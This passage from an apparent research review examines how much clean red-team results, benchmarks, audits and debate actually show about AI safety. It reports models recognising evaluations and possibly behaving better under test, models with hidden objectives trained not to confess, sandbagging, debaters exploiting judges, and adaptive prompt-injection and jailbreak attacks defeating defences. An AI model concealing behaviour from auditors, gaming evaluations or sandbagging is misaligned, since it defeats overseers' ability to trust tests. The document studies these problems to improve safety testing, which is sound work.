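The limit is not an estimate of the rate. Drug regulators tell companies to apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in trials, but *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is. A model's true failure rate may be zero, or it may be high enough to matter. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance of a clean result on 520 prompts, but would fail about 1,000 times in a million similar requests.

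Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". They mention a study that recorded no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 900.

### How far a clean result should move the odds

An upper limit does not show how much more likely the model is to be safe, because that also depends on how often a safe model would pass the test. Kaur uses q1 for the probability that one trial elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q0 for the probability that it does so from a safe one. After n independent trials without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

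[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

Kaur puts the unsafe model in the numerator, so a ratio below 1 favours safety, and its reciprocal is the factor by which the odds of safety rise. One bit of evidence is a doubling of those odds. In the table, a campaign is a whole attack by a person or program that adapts as it goes. The figures are for a reader who starts undecided.

| Test with no failures | q1 | q0 | Odds of safety rise by a factor of | Bits | Reader's probability of safety afterwards |
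|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts, rare harm | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 520 prompts, common harm | 0.01 | 0.005 | 13.7 | 3.78 | 0.93 |
| One campaign that discriminates well | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 | 3.17 | 0.90 |
| Five campaigns that discriminate poorly | 0.90 | 0.85 | 7.6 | 2.92 | 0.88 |
| Any number of campaigns that do not discriminate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In Kaur's illustrative campaign figures, testers would need about 4,400 prompts aimed at the rare harm to match one campaign that discriminates well, so they could gain a lot from better attackers.

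For the prompts, a "safe" model is one that fails half as often as the unsafe model, because safety reports most often claim a 50 per cent reduction in harm. The next table shows how many prompts a tester would need to run without a failure to raise the odds that the model is safe by a given factor.

| Odds of safety rise by a factor of | Unsafe model fails 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
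|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur uses these figures to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If an unsafe model would produce a harm once in 100 prompts, AdvBench is large enough for a clean result to raise the odds that the model is safe tenfold. If it would produce the harm once in 10,000 prompts, no benchmark in Kaur's review is large enough even to double those odds.

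Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. If the unsafe model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 3.78 bits of evidence and a single failure provides 2.77. Both results favour the safer model, so the comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The unsafe model should fail about five times and the safer one two or three times, so a single failure is a good score. With rarer harms, a failure counts against the model. At 1 in 1,000, a clean result multiplies the odds of safety by 1.3, whereas one failure divides them by 1.54. Even then, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, finding an input that causes a failure does not establish how often the model fails.

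If testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds that a model is the safe one when the unsafe model's failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such rare harms and look for other kinds of evidence. The threshold partly reflects the assumption that the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one. If the safe model never failed, half as many prompts would be enough for any given failure rate. But with 100,000 prompts, the threshold would still be 0.7 in 100,000, which is far too high to help with a catastrophic failure that might happen once in ten million requests.

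Developers can estimate some rare failure rates in another way. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model's next-word probabilities before and after safety training. They then shift those probabilities in the opposite direction to the training, past the original model, until failures become common. They label about 1,000 outputs at that setting, use the failures to calculate how fast the rate changes with the size of the shift, and extrapolate back to the trained model. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, at rates down to a few in 100,000, but one estimate was only about an eighth of the measured rate.

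This method needs the word probabilities of both versions, which an outside red team attacking a closed model would not normally have. Reichherzer and colleagues tried it on only one small model, which wrote short pieces of code in response to fixed prompts. The method estimates how often a known kind of failure follows a given prompt, so it would not reveal a dangerous prompt that nobody had thought of.

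### Near-duplicate prompts

All these calculations assume independent trials, but the people who build benchmarks often write many prompts from one template. A model that resists one version will probably resist the others. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274, and the upper limit on the failure rate roughly doubles, to 1.1 per cent. If every prompt in a family always gave the same result, the benchmark would amount to 52 trials and the limit would be 5.6 per cent. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide and wants published limits to come from a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

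Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 describes a test with 328 prompts and five responses to each. For four prompts, Claude produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this is 4 out of 328 prompts, not 4 out of 1,640 responses. The rate per response matters more to users, since responses are what they receive, but the card does not give enough information to calculate it.

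### Probes, campaigns and attempts

Kaur thinks an even easier mistake is to count each probe in a campaign as a separate trial. Suppose ten experts each send a model 100 probes, learning from every reply, and none succeeds. Counting these as 1,000 trials puts the upper limit on the success rate at 0.3 per cent. But the exercise consists of ten campaigns, and ten failures are compatible with a chance as high as 26 per cent that the next expert will succeed.

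The count is harder to interpret when an AI agent has to complete several stages to do harm. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a 2024 test of two Gemini 1.0 models. The testers divided a task into four stages and ran each model ten times from the start of each stage. Each model failed all 40 times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues asked how many attempts an agent with this record could make in real use before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1 per cent. They counted each try at a single stage as one attempt.

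The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. With 97.5 per cent confidence, 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8 per cent at every stage. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it must pass four stages in a row, and its chance of doing so from any given start is about 1 in 16,600. The clean result then covers 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact, computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total. Its chance of getting them within ten attempts is already 0.8 per cent, so the clean result covers only ten attempts.

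Both answers hold only if the agent never does better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points. The test doesn't check this, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work showing that stage-by-stage estimates can be too low.

### Test prompts unlike real ones

A red-team exercise that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those tested. If a model fails only on Welsh prompts and the testers use none, it will pass no matter how many other prompts they try.

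Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the real queries. This is not surprising, since most users are not trying to cause harm. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks may still be close to what real attackers write, but knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

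The difference matters more if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of transcripts, one from a simulated safety audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 10 per cent of pairs, Claude Opus 4.8 in 2 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 1 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 per cent. Using extra computing power to make each step of the audit more realistic raised the figures to 26, 7, 6 and 23 per cent.

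A model that can pick out an audit in a side-by-side comparison may not notice one while it is working, and Ahlqvist and colleagues say that current models rarely appear to game evaluations. But the more realistic audits elicited more worrying behaviour from three of the four models and less from GPT-5.5, so realism affects what testers find. If an unsafe model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, q1 would fall towards q0 and a clean result would be almost no evidence that a model is safe.

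### Types of attack that nobody tried

Even realistic prompts may leave out the type of attack that works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express this as an inequality for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a system survives the best available attacks of type c. Then

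lowest R(c) over the types tried ≥ lowest R(c) over all types

The two sides are equal only if the testers tried a type of attack against which the system is weakest. Suppose a system survives 99 per cent of scenarios against each of five types of attack but only 20 per cent against a sixth. Testers who leave out the sixth will report 99 per cent, and they could send a million more prompts of the other five types without finding the mistake.

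Attackers who are allowed to use every type of attack may not try each one properly. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but only 36 per cent when the attacker had to use one technique, turn injection.

Testers also tend to look for problems they already have in mind. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats the criticism that in-house red teams lack diversity and favour the developer's list of harms over those that users would name. It recommends public exercises, one of which enrolled 457 people from across the United States. A larger and more varied group will probably think of more types of attack, but nobody has a complete list, so the right-hand side of the inequality remains unknown.

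### Testing the testers on planted flaws

In an exercise with one positive control, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective, and three teams found it. One flaw in one model gives only a rough idea of the detection rate, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess.

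An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour after each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right. The last two columns of the table show the strongest evidence a clean audit could provide at that detection rate, assuming no false alarms and a reader who starts undecided.

| Auditor's access | Investigations that succeeded | Odds of safety rise by at most a factor of | Reader's probability of safety afterwards |
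|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| Chat, plus changes to the target's internal activity intended to make it honest | 22.3% | 1.3 | 0.56 |

Access to the model's internals did not guarantee better results. Attempts to make models honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads.

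Detection also depended on the flaw. With chat alone, the auditor identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. In the hardest group of models to audit, success averaged 22.2 per cent across all the tools, and no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points. An audit that finds nothing is therefore fairly good evidence against a conspicuous flaw but poor evidence against one that the model has learned to conceal. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of human auditors looking for models that hid their abilities classified only one of five correctly, and two of five after gaining permission to train them.

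The auditor in *AuditBench* knew that every model had a flaw, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, also included sound models. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as treating a known risk factor as protective. GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times without knowing which ones they had altered. It could query the models but not look inside them.

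GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96 per cent. The three audits of each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so Liu and Yang counted 24 independent trials, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 80 to 99 per cent. Treating all 72 audits as independent would have narrowed the interval to 88 to 99 per cent. The only flaw GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

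However, GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of unaltered models (88 per cent), compared with at least 96 per cent of audits of flawed ones. The mere fact that it reported a problem is therefore very weak evidence that a model is flawed, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. A clean report would be much better evidence that a model is safe, since 3 of the 24 audits of unaltered models produced one, compared with at most 3 of the 72 audits of flawed models. It would raise the odds of safety by a factor of at least three, though this figure is very uncertain because there were so few clean reports.

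These detection rates apply to other audits only if the auditor, the access and the flaws are similar. The flaws in Liu and Yang's study were mostly large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws from narrow, deliberate training may be easier to find than flaws that develop by themselves.

The number of controls also matters. If each missed flaw counts as a failure, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper limit on the share of flaws missed. For a red team that finds the flaw in all five of five controls, that limit is 45 per cent of such flaws, at 95 per cent confidence. A clean result from that team might therefore raise the odds of safety by a factor of only 2.2, even if the team never raises false alarms. Liu and Yang also wrote a program to look for their three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. That lowers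 the upper limit to 12 per cent and raises the factor to at least 8.5.

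## What changes when attackers adapt to the defence

Developers know which attacks are in the published test sets and design their defences to stop them. If a developer keeps adjusting a filter until it stops every attack in a set, the filter will pass a test on that set whether or not it would stop any other attack. The pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence that the filter stops other attacks.

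An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, works to find its weak points, and learns from each failed attempt. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified and restricted only by the threat model. If the developers change the defence, the attackers must be free to adapt again, as the researchers did with each improved version of KataGo.

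A fixed attack can also be too weak to test a defence. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, the fixed attack succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence added. Even a defence that did nothing would get a near-perfect score on that model. Some defences did stop a fixed attack that succeeded when no defence was added, but adaptive attacks got past most of these defences at least some of the time.

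*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50 per cent for adaptive attacks against defences that had done well against fixed ones. Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed rate covers 420 cases and the adaptive rate covers a "vulnerable subset" of 40.

### Re-testing the defences of image classifiers

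Researchers first met this problem with programs that recognise images. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people would still label it correctly, but the program gets it wrong. Many teams published defences, and other researchers soon broke most of them.

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of each defence had claimed, without mathematical proof, that it would withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Athalye and colleagues broke six completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's developers had set for attackers. The other two held up, though their developers had made modest claims. Under attack, one classifier still labelled 47 per cent of images correctly and the other 15 per cent.

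One broken defence, combined with training on adversarial examples, had a reported accuracy of 80 per cent under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 per cent, below the 47 per cent for a classifier with that training alone. They blame the weak attack used in training, which had not prepared the classifier for a stronger one.

Adaptive testing then became normal. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested 13 recent defences and broke all of them, although nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their own developers. Most gave no protection.

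A common mistake among developers was to test a new defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it. The attacks that worked were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried, so the developers had not lacked the tools to break their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to cover a variety of ideas, not at random, but they reported on every one they chose. If the 13 had been a random sample, the exact form of the rule of three would give a 95 per cent upper bound of 21 per cent on the share of such defences that survive re-testing.

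Between these two studies, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which set out rules based on the field's failures. The most important ones also apply to language models.

| Rule for testers | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| State the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities | Making a claim that nobody can refute, or that anybody can |
| Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works | Relying on a secret that may leak |
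| Use attacks that played no part in training | Rewarding a defence that resists only familiar attacks |
| Check that doubling the attacker's effort no longer raises the success rate | Stopping too early |
| Try the attack on defences already known to be broken | Mistaking a faulty attack for a strong defence |
| Count an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it | Understating what a well-equipped attacker could do |

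The last rule can make a large difference. If one attack breaks half the inputs and another breaks the other half, a tester who counts only the best attack will report a 50 per cent success rate, although an attacker with both would always succeed. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole list, so they want testers to think about why a particular defence might fail.

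### Repeated tries against language models

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported new tests of 12 defences for language models. Most of the defences had been near-perfect in their original tests, but in the new ones most failed more than 90 per cent of the time. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which also re-tested published defences, describes its results as the outcome of a harder test, not a correction of the original papers. On this view, the original figures may be accurate for the attacks of the time but should not be expected to hold against attackers who adapt.

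Some defences appear to do better. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection by giving an adaptive attacker 200 tries at each of 61 tasks. The attacker succeeded much less often against this defence than against three rivals. The developers raised the limit to 500 tries with one model and concluded that the good result did not depend on the smaller limit. But they ran the attack themselves, as had the developers of most of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, so an independent re-test would be much stronger evidence.

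*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Three models attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as one in which a coding assistant must protect a previous user's password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts, the replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defender started afresh each round. Each model defended in 315 battles, and the table shows the share that the attacker had won by each round.

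| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues submitted to ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.)

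Extra tries alone might explain the rise, so Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in three scenarios. With 15 tries, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who could not see them won none. In these scenarios, learning from failure mattered far more than the number of tries.

Jain and colleagues also saved the messages from 62 successful battles and sent them again, unchanged, to all three models. This in effect turned adaptive attacks into a fixed test set.

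| Attacks saved from battles against | Success against Opus 4.6 | Success against GPT-5.4 | Success against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Opus looks like the least safe model on attacks developed against Opus, and the safest on the other two sets. A fixed set of attacks is therefore a particularly weak opponent for any model it wasn't developed against, and new models are usually in that position.

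### Testers less capable than the system

An attacker also needs ability. To measure how much, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse. Each attacker then had up to 25 tries at getting the target to comply with each of 50 harmful requests, using methods that imitate human red-teamers. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

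More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For a typical target, the fitted curve is

log odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where the gap is the log odds of the attacker's exam score minus the log odds of the target's. To forecast how human testers will do, Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human red-teamer would score 89.8 per cent on the exam. The formula then gives these success rates.

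| Target's exam score | Predicted success of a human red-teamer |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 98% | 2% |

If the 50 requests were independent, a human red team would have about a 32 per cent chance of failing on all of them against the system in the last row. An attacker as capable as that system would succeed on about 16 of them on average. So when testers are weaker than the system, a low success rate partly reflects their weakness, and it may rise once more capable attacking models become available. Bengio and colleagues report that attack success rates have been falling but remain relatively high. Better safeguards may explain the fall, but models may also have become more capable than the people and programs testing them.

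The forecast is rough because a multiple-choice exam measures skill at attack or defence only indirectly. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training. An attacker trained for one purpose can also do far better than its general ability suggests, as the Go adversary did. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve might not capture such an attacker.

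A capable model is a poor opponent for testing a defence if it holds back. Jain and colleagues used attackers that kept their safety training, and they note that a model's refusals can limit the attacks it produces. In their experiment, Opus won 17 per cent of its battles as the attacker and GPT-5.4 only 5 per cent. Testers who used only GPT-5.4 would have missed most of the failures that the three attackers found between them.

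### When two attack success rates can be compared

Attack success rates from different exercises may not be comparable, because the result depends so much on the attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing them. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each rate accurately measures what it is supposed to measure.

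Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, had measured success differently for each. The researchers who made the comparison gave the first method 392 responses to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful, but gave the other method only one response. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful response each time, the chance of at least one in 392 is 98 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and for 83 per cent of them at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, also with about 50 tries, so most of that method's success may have come from repetition.

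The number of tries an attacker gets can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A always complies with 10 per cent of harmful requests and always refuses the rest, while system B has a 2 per cent chance of complying with any request on each try. With one try per request, the success rate is 10 per cent against A and 2 per cent against B, so B looks five times safer. By the sixth try, the success rate is higher against B than against A. After 50 tries it is 64 per cent against B and still 10 per cent against A.

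Errors by the judge can have the same effect. If a system's true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

α × (share of harmful responses the judge catches) + (1 − α) × (share of harmless responses it flags)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, 50 per cent of the responses from each of two systems are harmful, and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's responses correctly, yet the measured rates of harmful responses are 46 and 60 per cent. This happens if the judge catches 76 per cent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 per cent of harmless ones from the first system, but catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent from the second. If the second system were safer, with a true rate of 45 per cent, its measured rate would still be 57 per cent and it would look worse. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's errors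 separately for each system.

In Jain and colleagues' data, which model lost more battles depends on the scoring rule. Under the main rule, attackers won 25 battles against Opus and 30 against GPT-5.4. Under a broader rule, which also counts protected text that appears in a quotation or a refusal, they won 48 against Opus and 34 against GPT-5.4. Neither gap is large enough to rule out chance, so these results do not justify ranking either model above the other.

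### Realistic attackers and the cost of success

Some researchers think the strongest possible attacker is the wrong standard. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out that real attackers have limited budgets and will attack only if the reward justifies the cost. Security engineers have long rated systems by their "work factor", the effort needed to break in. By that measure, a model that complies only on the tenth try is better than one that complies immediately, though the attack success rate after ten tries is 100 per cent for both.

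Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing power, arguing that a defence is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. They are right about an increase that small, but a thousandfold increase could put an attack beyond most people's means. A better objection is that only the first attacker needs all that computing power, because others can reuse the attack. When Jain and colleagues sent saved attacks back to the model those attacks had already beaten, 67 per cent worked again, so later attackers may need little skill or money.

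Fixed tests are also easier to run after every update because they need much less time and computation. Jain and colleagues' 945 battles, by comparison, needed about 26,000 model calls and took roughly 104 hours in total. Because the attacks in a fixed test stay the same, a sudden rise in successes probably means that the update has damaged a safeguard. In *AutoDojo*, adaptive attacks sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, mostly against defences that were already weak. Carlini and colleagues consider withstanding fixed attacks necessary but far from sufficient, so a fixed test is useful mainly for the failures it finds.

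A developer might also object that any defence will fail if the attacker has no limits, and Carlini and colleagues agree. An attacker who may change a picture as much as they like can replace it with a different picture, and one who can tamper with the network doesn't need to fool it. Such an attacker beats good and bad defences alike, so a claim of security needs a threat model. Anyone who re-tests the defence should keep to that model or say clearly that they have gone beyond it.

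Within those limits, testers can plot the success rate against the attacker's effort instead of reporting it for a single level of effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues did this for ten models and three kinds of attack, measuring effort by the number of calculations the attack required. The table compares two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Attack | Success within ten tries, original | Success within ten tries, extra safety training | Trillions of calculations to reach 50% success, original | Trillions of calculations to reach 50% success, extra safety training |
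|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 86% | 83% | 21 | 25 |
| Intermediate | 98% | 75% | 31 | 45 |
| Most expensive | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189 |

The extra training made the model harder to break with the two cheaper attacks but easier to break with the most expensive one. An attacker who could choose would use the cheapest attack against either version, and the training made that attack about 16 per cent more expensive. A tester who used only the most expensive attack would miss this and conclude that the training had backfired.

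The unit used to measure an attacker's effort also matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the most computationally demanding attack needed 20 times as many calculations to reach 50 per cent success against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion. However, their measure includes the work of running the target, and a model 14 times larger needs about 14 times as many calculations for each response. Much of the apparent gain in security therefore comes from the extra calculations needed to run the larger model, which an attacker using a company's free chatbot would not have to perform. For that attacker, the number of tries would be a better measure.

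A curve also shows whether success was still rising when the test ended. Jain and colleagues' success rates were still rising after 15 rounds, so readers can't treat them as an upper limit for an attacker with 100 rounds. A curve that has levelled off is more reassuring, but only about attackers who use the same methods. Testers should therefore plot a separate curve for each kind of attacker in the threat model and use the same scoring rule for all of them.

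## Why debate theory assumes evenly matched debaters

The theory of debate assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so it doesn't have to ask how strong the opponent was, as testers of safeguards do. Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a liar should expect to lose. They hope that in every Nash equilibrium, where neither agent would gain by changing only its own strategy, both will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play will bring agents close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting agents will be about as capable as those trained without safety measures. This argument applies only to agents that argue about as well as possible, so it doesn't cover a single win over a poor debater.

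Irving and colleagues use a counting problem to show how much perfect play can help a weak judge. Alice says how many prime numbers there are below some large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. For the range below 1,048,576, this takes at most 20 splits, so the judge does some simple arithmetic and checks one number instead of about a million.

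More generally, if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge can do only fairly quick calculations, perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A single agent with no opponent could convince the same judge only of answers that are quick to check. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect, and concludes that even complex tasks need very few human judgements.

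Suppose Bob can't count primes and picks a half at random each time. Alice can confine her error to one half at every split, so Bob will follow it to the end only once in 1,048,576 debates on average. Under perfect play, Alice wins if and only if her total is correct, so her win settles the question. Against the guessing Bob, she wins with a false total 99.9999 per cent of the time, so her win is almost worthless as evidence. Alice has to be competent too, because if she gets the total right but miscounts one half, Bob can defeat a true answer.

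*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states the exact guarantee, which is that the agent proposing an answer has a winning strategy if and only if the answer is correct. But a trained model may not have learned that strategy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. A model can fail to learn the winning strategy, so the argument begins with the claim that the system has become good at the debate game. The developer would also have to show that the debaters didn't leave strategies unexplored during training.

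### Interested parties who can prove what they say

Economists reached a similar result earlier. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a decision-maker who gets information from people with a stake in the decision. They showed that when these people compete, even a naive decision-maker who never wonders what anyone is hiding can reach the decision that full information would support.

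The result holds only if the parties know the facts and can prove them. They may be vague or stay silent, but they can't get away with saying anything false. Their interests must also conflict enough that whenever the decision-maker is about to choose wrongly, at least one party would prefer the right decision. That party then has a reason to reveal the facts and the ability to prove them.

If there is only one interested party, the decision-maker has to be more sophisticated. When a car dealer won't state a car's mileage, a sensible buyer assumes the worst, which gives the dealer a reason to disclose any better figure. This works only if the buyer knows that the dealer knows the mileage.

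With two parties, the result fails if the one who should rebut a false claim lacks the evidence or the skill. Suppose that party rebuts a false claim with probability r, and a naive judge believes any claim that nobody rebuts. If true claims always win, the likelihood ratio for a win is 1/(1 − r), which is 10 when r is 0.9 but only about 1.1 when r is 0.1. In Anthony Ray Hinton's trial, the two sides had completely opposed interests, but this did not help the jury because the defence had no expert who could make its case convincingly.

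The opponent has to do even more in AI debate, because debaters can lie. Milgrom and Roberts assume that something already prevents false statements, whereas Irving and colleagues rely on the opponent to expose them.

### True answers that take longer to defend

Two equally able debaters may still have unequal tasks. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse a simple model in which a debater's only move is to reveal a fact. Both debaters know every fact, and neither lies, because the judge could check. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal, and hears only N facts from each side.

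Suppose an answer is true only if K facts all hold, and they do. Alice, who defends the answer, must reveal all K facts to prove it. Bob only has to avoid mentioning them, and can spend his turns on true but irrelevant facts. If K is 10 and each fact is as likely to hold as not, a judge who has seen five of them gives the answer a 1 in 32 chance of being true, so Bob wins.

Kovařík and Carey prove that N rounds of debate are always enough for a correct outcome if the question depends on at most N facts, because either debater can reveal them all. If the question depends on N + 1 facts, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

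The false answer wins partly because the judge ignores Bob's silence. If one of the ten facts had been false, Bob could have won at once by revealing it. His silence is therefore evidence for Alice, but only to the extent that he would have found the false fact. The table gives the probability that all ten facts are true, given that Alice reveals them in a fixed order and Bob exposes none as false.

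| Facts that Alice has shown | Judge ignores Bob's silence | Bob would expose a false fact 90% of the time | Bob would expose a false fact 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 24% | 76% |
| 8 | 25% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A judge who knows that Bob is reliable can reach the right answer much sooner, but if Bob is weak, Alice still has to prove nearly everything.

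The example also depends on limiting Alice to one fact at a time. In Irving and colleagues' version, she could claim that all ten facts hold and challenge Bob to name one that doesn't. Kovařík and Carey think general claims like this are probably critical to the success of debate.

A limit on rounds can also favour a side with a few strong arguments over one with many weaker ones. Suppose that 20 independent facts support the true answer, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and three support the false one, each with a ratio of 5. If each side presents one fact per round, a judge who began undecided gives the true answer a probability of only 2.6 per cent after three rounds. That probability doesn't pass 50 per cent until round 12, and it reaches 96 per cent after round 20.

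Longer debates also have problems. In Kovařík and Carey's model, a dishonest debater can stall by raising an unlikely problem that takes the opponent one or more turns to explain away. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that the word limits it tested, up to 150 words, stopped debaters from learning to exploit the judge. But they also leave an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error.

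### Flaws that neither debater can find

More time doesn't help if the honest debater cannot find the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported from tests with human debaters and judges that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution to it.

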